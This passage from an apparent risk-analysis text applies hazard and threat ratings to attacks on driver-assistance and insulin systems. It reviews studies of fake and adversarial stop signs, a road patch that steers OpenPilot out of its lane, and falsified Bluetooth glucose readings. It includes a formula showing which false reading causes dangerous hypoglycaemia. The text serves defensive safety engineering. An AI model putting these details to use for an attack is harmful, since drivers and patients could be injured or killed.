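In STPA-Sec terms, hiding a stop sign leads to a withheld brake command, and a false stop sign leads to an unneeded brake command. Memorisation makes the withheld command less likely and the unneeded one more likely. Wang told UC Irvine that it made spoofing a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected". An analyst who considered only hidden signs would rightly list memorisation as a barrier but would fail to list it as a cause too. A false sign therefore needs its own trace, from the pattern through the stored entry to unexpected braking or a wrong speed, and then to the vehicle behind.

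Tuning the memory does not remove the conflict between rejecting false signs and keeping real ones. Designers could require the system to recognise a sign in two of the five segments before storing it. If an attack has an 80% chance of succeeding in each segment, a false sign still gets through 99.3% of the time under this rule, while the chance of hiding a real sign rises from 33% to 74%. The rule helps more against a weak false sign, cutting the attack's success rate from 67% to 26% if the system has only a 20% chance of recognising the sign in each segment. Designers with a map of known signs could also reject any sign the map doesn't show, but the system would then ignore new or temporary signs.

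Memory also removes a barrier that the warehouse example relied on, a person taking the pattern down. Signs the team showed for one second were still in memory a minute later. A false sign on a roadside screen could therefore disappear before the car reaches the place where it acts on the sign, and an investigator would find nothing there.

For a false stop sign, the formula gives only the chance that the system records it. The car must also record it early enough to brake, which is why the pattern's range mattered so much in the simulation in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. A speed limit applies from the sign onwards, so recognising it in the last segment is early enough.

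An attacker can also make one sign read as another. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) groups such errors by what the vehicle would do: brake because a speed limit is read as the lowest one, speed up because it is read as the highest, or ignore a stop sign because it is read as a speed limit. The tests used research datasets of German and American signs, so the results are only at the model level, but the three groups could go directly into a hazard list. For the stop sign, the stricter product formula still applies, because the system stores the sign after one correct reading as the car approaches. For an altered speed limit, the outcome depends on whether the system keeps the first, latest or most frequent reading. The team's memory test used one sign at a time, so it does not show which reading is kept.

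### What the car does with the sign

The researchers measured what the dashboard showed. Whether an error there can affect how the car drives depends on the make. The manuals and product pages of four of the five candidate brands describe quite different connections between the display and the car's driving.

Toyota describes Road Sign Assist as a camera system that detects signs and displays them to the driver. Toyota's *Road Sign Assist (RSA)*, from a manual for a newer generation, says the system can also flash the display and sound a buzzer, for instance when the car passes between two no-entry signs. Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, from a CX-30 manual for a market outside the US, also describes signs shown on a display. The Mazda system shows a no-entry sign only at about 80 km/h or less, which would also filter out a false one at motorway speeds.

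Hyundai's *Intelligent Speed Limit Assist Operation*, which covers a different model from the Tucson, describes an arrow that prompts the driver to raise or lower the cruise control speed when the limit changes. Some versions can change the set speed automatically.

According to Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a Model 3 with this feature switched on slows to a halt at stop signs whenever cruise control or the Autosteer steering system is active. Tesla warns drivers that the system may wrongly detect a stop sign and slow down unexpectedly. At a green light, a driver can prevent the stop by briefly pressing the accelerator. At a stop sign, the car ignores this until it has halted, so the driver cannot use it to prevent a stop for a falsely detected sign. Drivers can also take over by braking, but that slows the car too.

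| Attack | If the car only displays signs | If the car reacts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden stop sign | The driver gets no reminder but can still see the sign | The car continues towards the junction unless the driver brakes |
| False stop sign | An icon appears with no sign on the road to match it | The car brakes on an open road, and a vehicle behind may hit it |
| False low limit | A wrong number appears, perhaps with a warning | Cruise control slows the car well below the speed of the traffic |
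| False high limit | A wrong number appears, and the driver may follow it | Cruise control speeds up |

When the car only displays the sign, any harm depends on how the driver responds, and the driver can also see the road. The driver is a strong barrier against a hidden or false stop sign, because a pattern made for a camera rarely fools a person. In the T2I study, 121 people judged whether images contained a real sign. Only 21% said yes for the new pattern, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Their task was easier than a driver's, because they were looking at images and answering a direct question rather than checking the roadside in traffic.

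Wrong speed limits are harder for drivers to notice. A limit stays in force long after its sign has gone by, so a driver who missed the sign can rely only on the dashboard, where a wrong number looks the same as a correct one. Toyota's *Owner's Manual Excerpt for Driver Support Systems*, for the 2023 Camry, tells drivers not to rely too much on the assistance systems and holds them responsible for watching their surroundings, but that doesn't make a wrong number any easier to notice.

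If the car reacts to signs by itself, the driver can still correct an error, but has only a few seconds to notice it and act before the car reaches the junction or the vehicle behind reaches the car. Because the cars are anonymous, nobody outside the team can tell whether car 2, which two attacks fooled every time, brakes for stop signs or only shows an icon. UC Irvine announced that such attacks can make cars ignore road commands, make emergency stops for no reason or speed. Those consequences are inferences, because all 30 test combinations recorded only what the dashboard showed.

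An attacker may be able to make a car brake without using an adversarial pattern. *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs* (Loveday, 2020) describes a video in which a British YouTube channel used fake road signs to change the speed limit in a Model 3 and to create stop points. The test was informal and covered only one car, but it shows why the hazard list should include "false sign" without specifying the cause. Training the model against printed adversarial patterns would not protect it from a good copy of a real sign.

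### Later tests and older software

The T2I study (November 2025) also tested two production cars from leading brands, again unnamed. One did not recognise stop signs, so the researchers used patterns meant to be read as a 5 km/h speed limit and, on one car, a "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the patterns in front of the car or to the side and drove past ten times in each arrangement on a sunny afternoon, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign left over from one run would not count in the next. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs.

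The rate was 97% for false signs and 6.67% for hidden ones, as expected from the two formulas. The comparison is loose because the cars and the attacks were different, and a better pattern would also raise the rate. Here too, the researchers recorded only the display. A false 5 km/h limit could make a car with automatic speed adjustment slow sharply on a motorway, but they did not test that on the road, and the needless stops happened only in the simulator.

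Speed is another reason not to apply the Irvine figures to ordinary roads. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. The slower car has many more chances to recognise the sign, so the tests on the parking roof probably made hiding attacks look harder than they would be on a street. The extra time would also give the car more chances to detect a false sign, making those attacks look easier.

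Wang's team estimated that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. The team counted all sales of the five candidate brands but tested only one model from each of four. Models of the same brand can have different cameras and software, so the test directly covers a smaller share.

The cars are from the 2023 and 2024 model years, and their makers may have changed the software since. The team reported the two successful attacks to the manufacturer of car 2, which gave it a reason to do so. An update could also add or remove spatial memorisation, or make a car that only displays signs brake for them automatically, without any visible change to the car. An analyst who relies on a measured rate would have to check it again after each update that affects sign recognition, starting with the memory test, which needs only an ordinary sign and about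 a minute per run.

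## A lane-centring attack and the time a driver has to react

A wrong speed limit on a dashboard can cause harm only if the driver or the cruise control responds to it. Automated lane centring removes that step because it steers the car itself. A camera model finds the lane lines, and the system keeps the car midway between them. The system is Level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

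Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, used a patch on the road surface to make a lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before the driver could react. The patch looks like a dirty repair to the asphalt and does not change the painted lane lines. The team attacked OpenPilot, the open-source system that also supplied the controller for the stop-sign simulations, and mainly tested a version from December 2019.

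### From the lane lines to the steering wheel

In lane centring, the camera model finds points along the left and right lane lines, and a program fits a curve through each set. A controller then plans a path between the two curves and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. The steering system turns the wheel towards that angle no faster than a set limit, which in the study was 0.25° every 10 milliseconds.

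This limit makes a single bad frame harmless. Even if the controller commands 90°, the wheel turns by at most 1.25° before the next frame arrives, and at 45 mph that moves the car 0.3 mm sideways. The attack therefore has to mislead the model frame after frame, while the car's drift keeps changing the camera image.

If it succeeds, the drift accelerates. For a car whose wheels keep turning at a constant rate, the sideways distance is roughly

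y = v² r t³ / (6L)

where v is the speed, r the rate at which the front wheels turn, t the time and L the distance between the axles. Take a car at 45 mph with 2.7 m between its axles, whose front wheels turn one degree for every 16 degrees at the steering wheel. The formula then gives y = 0.68 t³ metres. On a narrow local road the car has to move only 0.285 m to touch the line, which takes about 0.75 seconds.

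Sato and colleagues found that their patch drove the car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average over highways and local roads, almost as fast as the steering limit allowed. A stricter limit would add little time, because the time to leave the lane grows only with the cube root of the reduction in the limit. Increasing it from 0.75 to 2.5 seconds would take a limit about 37 times lower, and the car could then hardly follow a bend.

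### What the team tested

An attack counted as a success if the car touched the lane line within 2.5 seconds, which the team took as a driver's average reaction time. To touch the line, a centred car must move sideways by half the difference between the lane's width and its own. A Toyota RAV4 is about 2.13 m wide with its mirrors, so on a 3.6 m highway lane it must move 0.735 m.

| Test | The patch | The car | Result |
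|---|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | Added to the video by computer | A simple model of its motion | Lane departure in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios |
| Road at 1:12 scale | Printed on paper | A stationary camera and the steering command only | 24.5° to the left, against 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | Simulated | Simulated, from 18 starting positions on each of two roads | Collision with a barrier or an oncoming truck in all 360 runs |
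| Toyota Camry on a dead-end road | None, the team fed false lane data into the software | Real, at about 28 mph | Collision with cardboard boxes in all 10 runs |

The 97.5% success rate is for the faintest of three patterns, and the other two worked in every scenario. Length mattered more than visibility. A 12 m patch succeeded in 66% of scenarios, and a 36 m patch succeeded in all of them. The simulator tests used a 70 m patch, so those collisions happened under conditions easier for the attack than those in the recorded drives.

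The Camry test best shows how the barriers behave. Without the false data, the car never touched a box. The lane departure warning did not sound in any of the ten runs, because it relies on the same lane detection as the steering and so fails with it. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before the collision, when the car was less than 6 m from the boxes. The automatic emergency brakes never engaged. Sato and colleagues cite the Camry's manual, according to which the system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. A cardboard box is probably a weaker target for the car's sensors than a truck, so the brakes might work better in real traffic.

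None of these tests covered the whole chain, since the team never drove the real car over a patch. They said this was because OpenPilot would not engage on the Camry below 28 mph and they had no private track. They also tested only one system, so they could not tell whether Tesla's or General Motors' lane centring would fail in the same way.

### The driver's reaction time

The 2.5 seconds come from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act on it. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds. Sato and colleagues chose the lowest figure to avoid overstating their attack.

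The handbook's figure is for braking, though, and drivers who are already steering can correct their course faster. Sato and colleagues reply that someone who has handed over the steering is in the same position as a driver whose foot is off the brake. That is plausible, but they did not measure how drivers respond when a car starts to drift. A driver with both hands on the wheel would feel it turn and might well react in less than 2.5 seconds. Drivers can also be much slower. In a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot that the team cites, 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working.

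A driver could also take over on seeing the patch, before the car begins to drift. The team showed 100 people pictures of the road ahead and asked whether they would take over. For pictures from one second before the lane departure, fewer than 25% said they would, even with the most visible pattern. For pictures from 2.5 seconds before, fewer than 15% said they would with the two fainter patterns, about as many as with a clean patch. The survey excluded people who would not let the system drive on the unaltered road, so it leaves out the wariest drivers.

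If the car leaves its lane 0.9 seconds after the attack starts and the driver reacts at 2.5 seconds, the car is over the line for at least 1.6 seconds. Whether it crashes and hurts anyone depends on what is in its path during that time.

### Tests since 2020

Two later studies fill gaps in this chain. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tested an attack in which sunlight passes through openings in a roadside object and casts bright stripes on the asphalt, which lane detectors detected as lane lines. In simulation, OpenPilot left its path in up to 100% of runs. In a test with a real car using a Comma 3X, a newer OpenPilot device, the car left its lane and hit a barrier. That single experiment covers every step from the altered road to the collision, which Sato's team had to piece together. In a simulated drive, 83.6% of participants failed to notice the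 pattern. Tracking the lines over time, as the stop-sign software tracks signs, blocked 58.5% to 68.0% of the false lanes.

The other study, *LanEvil* (2024), found that the hazard exists without an attacker. It applied the 0.285 m criterion to OpenPilot in a simulator at up to 45 mph, and damage to the road surface pushed the car over the limit within 2.5 seconds in 92.31% of frames. That is a share of frames, so it does not mean that 92% of damaged roads are dangerous.

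In the simulations for *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, OpenPilot also ran close to the lane lines in fast bends on undamaged roads with no attack. A car that is already off centre can cross the line by drifting less than 0.285 m.

### Rating the hazard with HARA

Carmakers rate hazards with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the method in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers describe a hazardous event, a failure combined with a driving situation, and give it three scores.

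| Score | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never happens | Drivers control it without difficulty |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year, or under 1% of driving time | At least 90% avoid it |
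| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | About monthly, or 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% avoid it |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive, or over 10% of driving time | – |

A zero in any column ends the rating. Otherwise the scores determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D carrying the strictest requirements for development and testing. The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding the three scores produces the same result: 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. A lower total is rated QM, for quality management, which means ordinary good practice is enough.

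In the lane-centring case, the event to rate is the system steering the car over the centre line of a local road at 45 mph while another vehicle approaches. A head-on collision at that speed can kill, so severity is S3. Controllability is C3 if the car crosses the line after 0.9 seconds. It would still be C3 if drivers had much longer, because only 60% of drivers in the Autopilot study avoided a crash when they had 6.2 seconds to react. Exposure is E3, assuming that drivers spend 5% of their time on such a road with lane centring on and an oncoming vehicle close enough to hit. The three ratings sum to 9, which gives ASIL C.

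The resulting safety goal, "lane centring must not steer the car out of its lane without the driver's request", inherits the ASIL C rating. Engineers often meet a high level by combining several barriers, but this works only if the barriers are independent, so the Camry's lane departure warning, which stayed silent, would not count.

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) fully analysed a generic system for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. They combined HARA with STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions, and derived five safety goals and 47 functional safety requirements. The analysis covers malfunctions in the electronics but not perception failures with other causes, so it excludes a road patch that misleads a working camera and model. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) later examined hazards that arise without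 a fault, in a more automated highway system, in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*.

### Rating the attack with TARA

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard. Analysts start with a damage scenario, which here is that the car crosses into oncoming traffic and people in both vehicles die.

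They rate its impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible in four categories: safety, finance, operation and privacy. Life-threatening or fatal injuries count as severe for safety, so this impact is severe. The attack path is the series of steps that leads to this harm. The attacker obtains and studies the same lane-centring system, prepares a patch for one stretch of road and lays it. A car with that system then drives over the patch with lane centring on, and the driver does not recover in time.

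The next step is to rate the attack's feasibility, for which the standard offers several methods. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), uses the one that adds up points for the effort an attacker needs. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low and 25 or more very low. The road patch can be scored in two quite different ways on the survey's scales.

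| What the attacker needs | Points on the scale | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | None 0, partial 5, full 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity, by distance | Under 100 m 0, under 10 m 1, under 1 m 4, under 0.1 m or remote 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several made to order 9 | 7 | 4 |
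| Total | | 25, very low | 11, high |

The largest difference is in knowledge. Sato and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the system, which scores 11 points on this scale. But the standard's own scale rates how closely a developer guards the information, and anyone can download OpenPilot's code, so the entry would be 0. The equipment entry depends on whether the analyst treats a printed road patch as made to order or as something a print shop can supply.

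Kühr and colleagues turn impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. Their matrix matches the formula

R = max(1, round(5 × I × F / 16))

where I is the impact and F the feasibility, each from 1 to 4. With a severe impact (I = 4), very low feasibility gives a risk of 1 and high feasibility gives 5. The two mixed readings, with totals of 22 and 14, give 3 and 4. So the same attack can land almost anywhere on the scale, depending on two entries that reasonable analysts could dispute.

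Kühr and colleagues left out elapsed time, the fifth factor in the standard, because most of the attacks in their survey exploit properties of the hardware. Adding three points for preparation time would raise the lenient total from 11 to 14, which is medium feasibility. They also measured the window of opportunity as the distance at which researchers had tested the attack, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to work on a road unnoticed. They gave a lane-detection attack in their survey a risk of 3, based on major impact and medium feasibility. ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a formula for combining the two, so a company using a different matrix could get a different number from the same ratings.

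The last step is to decide what to do about the risk. Sato and colleagues tried five filters that clean up the camera image. At settings that did not impair normal driving, the attack still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios. They thought comparing the detected lanes with a detailed map was more promising, though production cars at this level generally had no such map.

### When the attacker chooses the place

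HARA's exposure score assumes that the failure and the dangerous situation coincide by chance, which is true for broken parts. If a steering sensor fails at a random moment, an oncoming vehicle is close by only some of the time, so a low exposure score rightly lowers the rating. But an attacker can lay the patch on a busy two-lane road just before a bend, so that the failure and the dangerous situation occur together.

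The worst mistake is to treat the attack itself as part of the situation. Hardly any driver meets a malicious road patch, so an analyst might enter E1, which lowers the rating for the same fatal collision from ASIL C to A. *LanEvil* gives even an analyst who cares only about accidents a reason to reject E1, because ordinary road damage can have the same effect as a patch and is far more common. Analysts have three better options.

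One option is to leave exposure at its natural value and move the attacker's likelihood into TARA's feasibility rating. The local-road event then stays at ASIL C, the attack gets a separate risk value between 1 and 5, and each scale keeps its meaning. But feasibility measures how much effort an attack takes, not how often someone will try it. And since the HARA result doesn't change, a high risk value adds nothing to the safety requirements for the steering unit unless the two teams talk to each other.

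Another option is to set exposure to its maximum, E4, for every hazard that an attacker could cause. This raises the event from ASIL C to ASIL D. The approach is simple and errs on the safe side, but it raises the ratings even of hazards whose attacks would need several experts and months of work. If most hazards end up at D, the rating no longer helps to set priorities. A higher ASIL also brings stricter development and lower rates of hardware faults, but neither stops a pattern from fooling a model that works as designed. A higher ASIL would help mainly where it forces engineers to add an independent barrier.

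The third option is to rate the harm on the condition that the attack takes place, as in the warehouse example. Traffic then enters as a number. With q oncoming vehicles per hour at random intervals, all travelling as fast as the car, the car meets them at a rate of 2q per hour, because both sides are moving. If it stays over the line for T hours, then

P(oncoming vehicle) = 1 − e^(−2qT)

With T at 1.6 seconds, the probability is 23% at 300 vehicles an hour and 55% at 900. Multiplying by the patch's success rate of 97.5% hardly changes either figure. At 30 vehicles an hour, on a quiet night, the probability is under 3%, but a patch laid then will still be on the road at rush hour.

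| Treatment of likelihood | Result for the local-road event |
|---|---|
| Count the patch as a rare situation (E1) | ASIL A |
| Natural exposure (E3), attacker's effort in TARA | ASIL C, and a separate risk of 1 to 5 |
| Exposure fixed at its maximum (E4) | ASIL D |
| Conditional on the attack | A 23% to 55% chance of meeting a vehicle, no ASIL |

The conditional figure shows how much each barrier reduces the risk. For instance, cutting the driver's reaction time from 2.5 to 1.7 seconds would halve the time over the line and lower the figure from 55% to 33%. The figure does not account for how rarely the condition holds. The patch affects only cars that run the targeted software with lane centring switched on, which may be a tiny share of those that pass.

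The dispute makes no difference for some events. Cars drive beside highway barriers on almost every long trip, so the highway crash in the simulator already has a natural exposure of E4, which an attacker cannot raise. Its ASIL depends on severity, and is C for S2 and D for S3.

For lane centring, the first option is the most defensible default because its HARA result holds for road damage as well as attacks. The analyst can then check whether E4 would change any design decision, and use the conditional figure to compare barriers.

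### What the standards cover

Five standards each cover a different part of the road-patch attack. The table draws largely on the comparison in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026).

| Standard | Subject | Attacks as causes of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics | HARA does not rate attacks, and the text does not mention neural networks |
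| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken, for example from the limits of a sensor or a model | Covers the weakness that the patch exploits, but leaves deliberate attacks to ISO/SAE 21434 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity, with TARA as its method | Attacks are its subject, and injury enters as one of four kinds of impact |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Treats lack of robustness as a safety problem and recommends redundancy and robustness tests |
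| UL 4600 (2022) | The safety argument for autonomous products | Names adversarial vulnerability and requires developers to justify their safety claims |

Of the five standards, UL 4600 comes closest to treating an adversarial pattern as a cause of harm. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out that it and ISO/PAS 8800 both connect model errors with system failures. A company could follow the other three correctly and still miss the patch. The ISO 26262 team would set it aside because no component has failed, and the ISO 21448 team would do so because someone put it there on purpose. The cybersecurity team might concentrate on intruders in the car's networks, which a patch on the road never touches.

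Eslami and Yu (2025) make a related criticism of ISO/SAE 21434 in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, arguing that its threat models assume deterministic components with predictable behaviour. They are concerned with AI assistants that plan and remember, but part of their argument also applies to lane detection. A trained detector can be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same image, and still be unpredictable on an untested road surface.

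### Joining the two ratings

Pavlitska and colleagues propose to close this gap with a single workflow for camera perception in cars at Level 3 or above. HARA and TARA share one definition of the system. HARA then lists and rates hazards, TARA lists and rates threats, and the analysts compare the resulting safety and security goals. The researchers apply the workflow to five weaknesses of neural networks, including the lack of robustness that adversarial attacks exploit.

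In the HARA table, the hazard for robustness is misclassification from "crafted adversarial inputs". Controllability is C3 because a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. Lane centring also scores C3, because its driver is present but has too little time to react. The hazard already includes an attack, so the exposure problem recurs in the joint workflow. An analyst who scores the rarity of attacks under exposure and their difficulty under feasibility lowers the risk rating for the same event twice.

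The TARA table has three threats for robustness.

| Threat | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A crafted object in the scene disturbs the sensor data | Medium, because it needs physical access | High |
| Manipulated training images make the model misbehave in certain contexts | High, because injection is easy | High |
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the model see an empty road | Medium, because it needs physical proximity | High |

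All three are rated high, so the table does not help a team decide which to deal with first. The grades are also coarser than the risk values from 1 to 5 in ISO/SAE 21434. The comparison between the two branches works better, because it can show a difference that separate teams could easily miss. Implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, are rated a fairly minor safety problem but a larger security one, because an attacker could provoke them deliberately.

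Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, with no incident data or expert panel to check them. This is acceptable for demonstrating a workflow, but a company could not adopt the ratings unchanged. For a Level 2 car, the 0.9 seconds measured in the road-patch study belong under controllability, provided that someone also measures how fast drivers respond to a drifting steering wheel. Neither table has a place yet for closed-loop failure rates. Under the table's criteria, the original and redesigned stop-sign patterns would both get medium feasibility and a high risk, although the simulated car ran the sign far more often with the redesigned ones.

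## False glucose readings and an insulin overdose

People with type 1 diabetes no longer make insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues absorb glucose from the blood. They depend on insulin systems to supply it day and night, in amounts that match their food and activity. If a system gives too much, they may have an hour or more to respond, compared with the second or two a driver has to correct a car drifting out of its lane, but nobody can take the insulin back out.

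### The loop and its thresholds

A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes and sends each reading to a phone app over Bluetooth. The app sends these readings, along with recent meals and insulin doses, to a predictive model, often on a remote server. The model forecasts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the system uses the forecast to calculate an insulin dose. The app either shows the dose to the patient or sends it straight to a pump the patient wears. The insulin lowers the patient's glucose, the sensor measures the new level, and the cycle repeats.

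Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* that the automated insulin systems on the market did not use machine learning, although some may soon. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised apps such as d-Nav, which use machine learning to recommend a dose. So for now, a person usually has to act on a model's recommendation before a pump delivers insulin.

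Doctors generally aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Below 70 the patient has hypoglycaemia, and below 54 it is severe and can lead to seizures, coma or death. High glucose mostly does its damage over years. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) note in *GlucOS* that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. Injected insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully, so an overdose can keep lowering glucose long after someone notices the mistake. Patients treat low glucose by eating sugar, which they can't do while asleep.

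| Link | In the insulin loop | What could break the chain here |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's action | Someone alters readings on their way from the sensor to the app | A properly secured wireless link |
| Model output | The model forecasts high glucose | Earlier readings and doses that point the other way |
| Dose | The system recommends or orders extra insulin | A dose limit, or a patient who doubts the number |
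| Insulin in the body | The pump delivers it, and it acts for up to six hours | Withholding later insulin |
| Physical state | Glucose falls below 70, then below 54 | Food, and the glucose that the liver releases |
| Person exposed | The patient is asleep, alone or unaware | An alarm, or someone else in the house |
| Harm | Seizure, coma or death | Sugar or emergency treatment |

How far glucose falls depends on how wrong the reading is. Zhou, Ren and Kouzel (2022), in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, describe a controller that uses a common correction formula:

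dose = (reading − target) / F

Here F is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin produces. They estimate F as 1,700 divided by the patient's total daily insulin, which they take as 0.55 units per kilogram of body weight. A 70 kg person would need 38.5 units a day, so one unit would lower their glucose by about 44 mg/dL.

Suppose the true glucose is 90, the target is 120 and the falsified reading is 180. The formula gives 60 / 44, or about 1.4 units. That dose lowers glucose by 60, from 90 to 30. In general,

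final glucose = true glucose − (false reading − target)

F cancels out, so a child would get a smaller dose than an adult but have the same fall in glucose. For a patient at 90, any false reading above 140 leads to hypoglycaemia, which is severe if the reading is above 156.

This straight-line rule overstates the fall from a single dose, because the liver keeps releasing glucose. But if a false high reading persists, the controller orders more insulin. Controllers usually subtract the insulin that is still active before ordering more, which stops them from repeating the same correction every five minutes. As the body absorbs the insulin, that subtraction shrinks while the reading stays high, so the controller orders more to make up the difference. By the time the patient has absorbed the whole first correction, the controller has ordered at least that much again, unless some limit stops it.

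### An attack that ends at the forecast

In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) tested the case in the second row of the table. They assumed an attacker who did not know the model's structure but could change the sensor's readings on the Bluetooth link and read the patient's other data, such as meals and doses, from the phone. They relied on published Bluetooth weaknesses for the first step of the attack, and altered recorded readings from a public dataset of six people with type 1 diabetes rather than breaking into a live system.

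The researchers wanted to study Dreamed Advisor Pro, an authorised app, but its algorithm is confidential, so they used a published forecasting model, with one version for each patient and one for all six together. Without an attack, the typical forecasting error was about 18 mg/dL. A program then searched for altered readings that would push the forecast into the high range, which they set at above 125 for a fasting patient and above 180 after a meal. They kept the altered readings between those thresholds and 499, the highest value in the dataset.

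| True state → forecast | Fasting, hardest patient | Fasting, easiest patient | After a meal, hardest patient | After a meal, easiest patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal → high | 67.4% | 100% | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low → high | 72.4% | 100% | 28.0% | 100% |

The attack succeeded more often on fasting patients because the lower threshold required a smaller change. Success rates also varied widely between patients. Patient 5 was the easiest target in every column, while patients 2 and 3 were the hardest for the two rows. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that a richer history makes a patient's model harder to attack, but six patients are too few to test that.

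The false readings were already in the high range, so a model that forecast high glucose from them was largely working as intended. Training it to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes would not help much when the input is false. The model still acted as a partial barrier for patient 3 after a meal, when 72% of the attempts to make low glucose look high failed.

Elnawawy and colleagues write that the error "would cause a potentially fatal insulin overdose", but they measured only the forecasts and did not calculate a dose or simulate what it would do to a patient. The inference is reasonable for a forecast of 250 mg/dL. It is much weaker for a fasting patient whose true glucose is 110 and whose forecast is 126. The attack counts as a success in that case, although the gap is smaller than the model's usual error. With a target of 120, the correction formula would give that patient about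 0.14 units of insulin, enough to lower glucose by 6 mg/dL. The controller that Zhou, Ren and Kouzel describe corrects only readings above 150, so it would give no correction.

Elnawawy and colleagues also reviewed 20 FDA-authorised devices from 13 fields of medicine. For each, they identified the type of algorithm, looked for published attacks on that type, and estimated the worst result of a wrong output. They found attacks for every type, though they had to guess the algorithm in six cases. They judged that a wrong output from eight of the devices, including the d-Nav and One Drop diabetes systems, could be fatal, and that one from two others could cause blindness. For 11 of the 20, the public documents included no security risk assessment.

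The review counted a wrong output as potentially fatal when doctors use the device for urgent treatment or diagnosis and would have no time to check the output. This is a sensible way to decide which devices to examine first, but the review did not measure any of the steps between the known attack and the worst case.

### Simulated patients

Researchers can't ethically give a volunteer an overdose to fill in those steps, so they use mathematical models of the body. Zhou, Ren and Kouzel connected two such simulators to two insulin controllers. One simulator, Glucosym, has models of ten real adults with type 1 diabetes. The other, UVA-Padova, has 30 virtual patients, and the FDA has approved it for pre-clinical testing. Glucosym follows insulin through the body with four equations:

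dI₁/dt = (D/C − I₁) / τ₁

dI₂/dt = (I₁ − I₂) / τ₂

dE/dt = p × (S × I₂ − E)

dG/dt = −(g + E) × G + L + R

D is the rate at which the pump delivers insulin. I₁ is the insulin under the skin, I₂ is the insulin in the blood, E is the insulin's effect and G is the patient's glucose. L is the glucose that the liver releases and R is the glucose from food. The other letters are constants that differ between patients.

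The first three equations each add a delay, which is why stopping the pump doesn't stop the fall. The fourth gives the level at which glucose would settle if nothing else changed:

G = (L + R) / (g + E)

If the patient isn't eating and g is small, doubling the insulin effect roughly halves the glucose level. A patient who is steady at 100 mg/dL overnight would drift towards 50 if a false reading kept the pump at twice the right rate. Unlike the straight-line rule, this equation can't produce a glucose level below zero.

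To check the simulators, Zhou and colleagues ran them with the actual insulin doses of five people from a six-month clinical trial. In one example, the simulated glucose matched the real record well for six hours, then diverged because of food and activity that were not in the simulator's inputs. With patient profiles estimated from the trial, UVA-Padova also reproduced very high and very low readings poorly. This is a weakness for studying overdoses, because the injuries happen when glucose is low.

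In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) used these simulators to generate faults. They ran 17,640 simulations with 20 virtual patients, ten from each simulator. Every run lasted 12.5 hours and began at a safe glucose level, with no meals or exercise, like a night after dinner. For a random period, a program changed either the glucose value or the insulin rate inside the controller by freezing it, adding to it, subtracting from it, or setting it to a high or low limit. For example, it might make a glucose reading 32 or 64 mg/dL too high.

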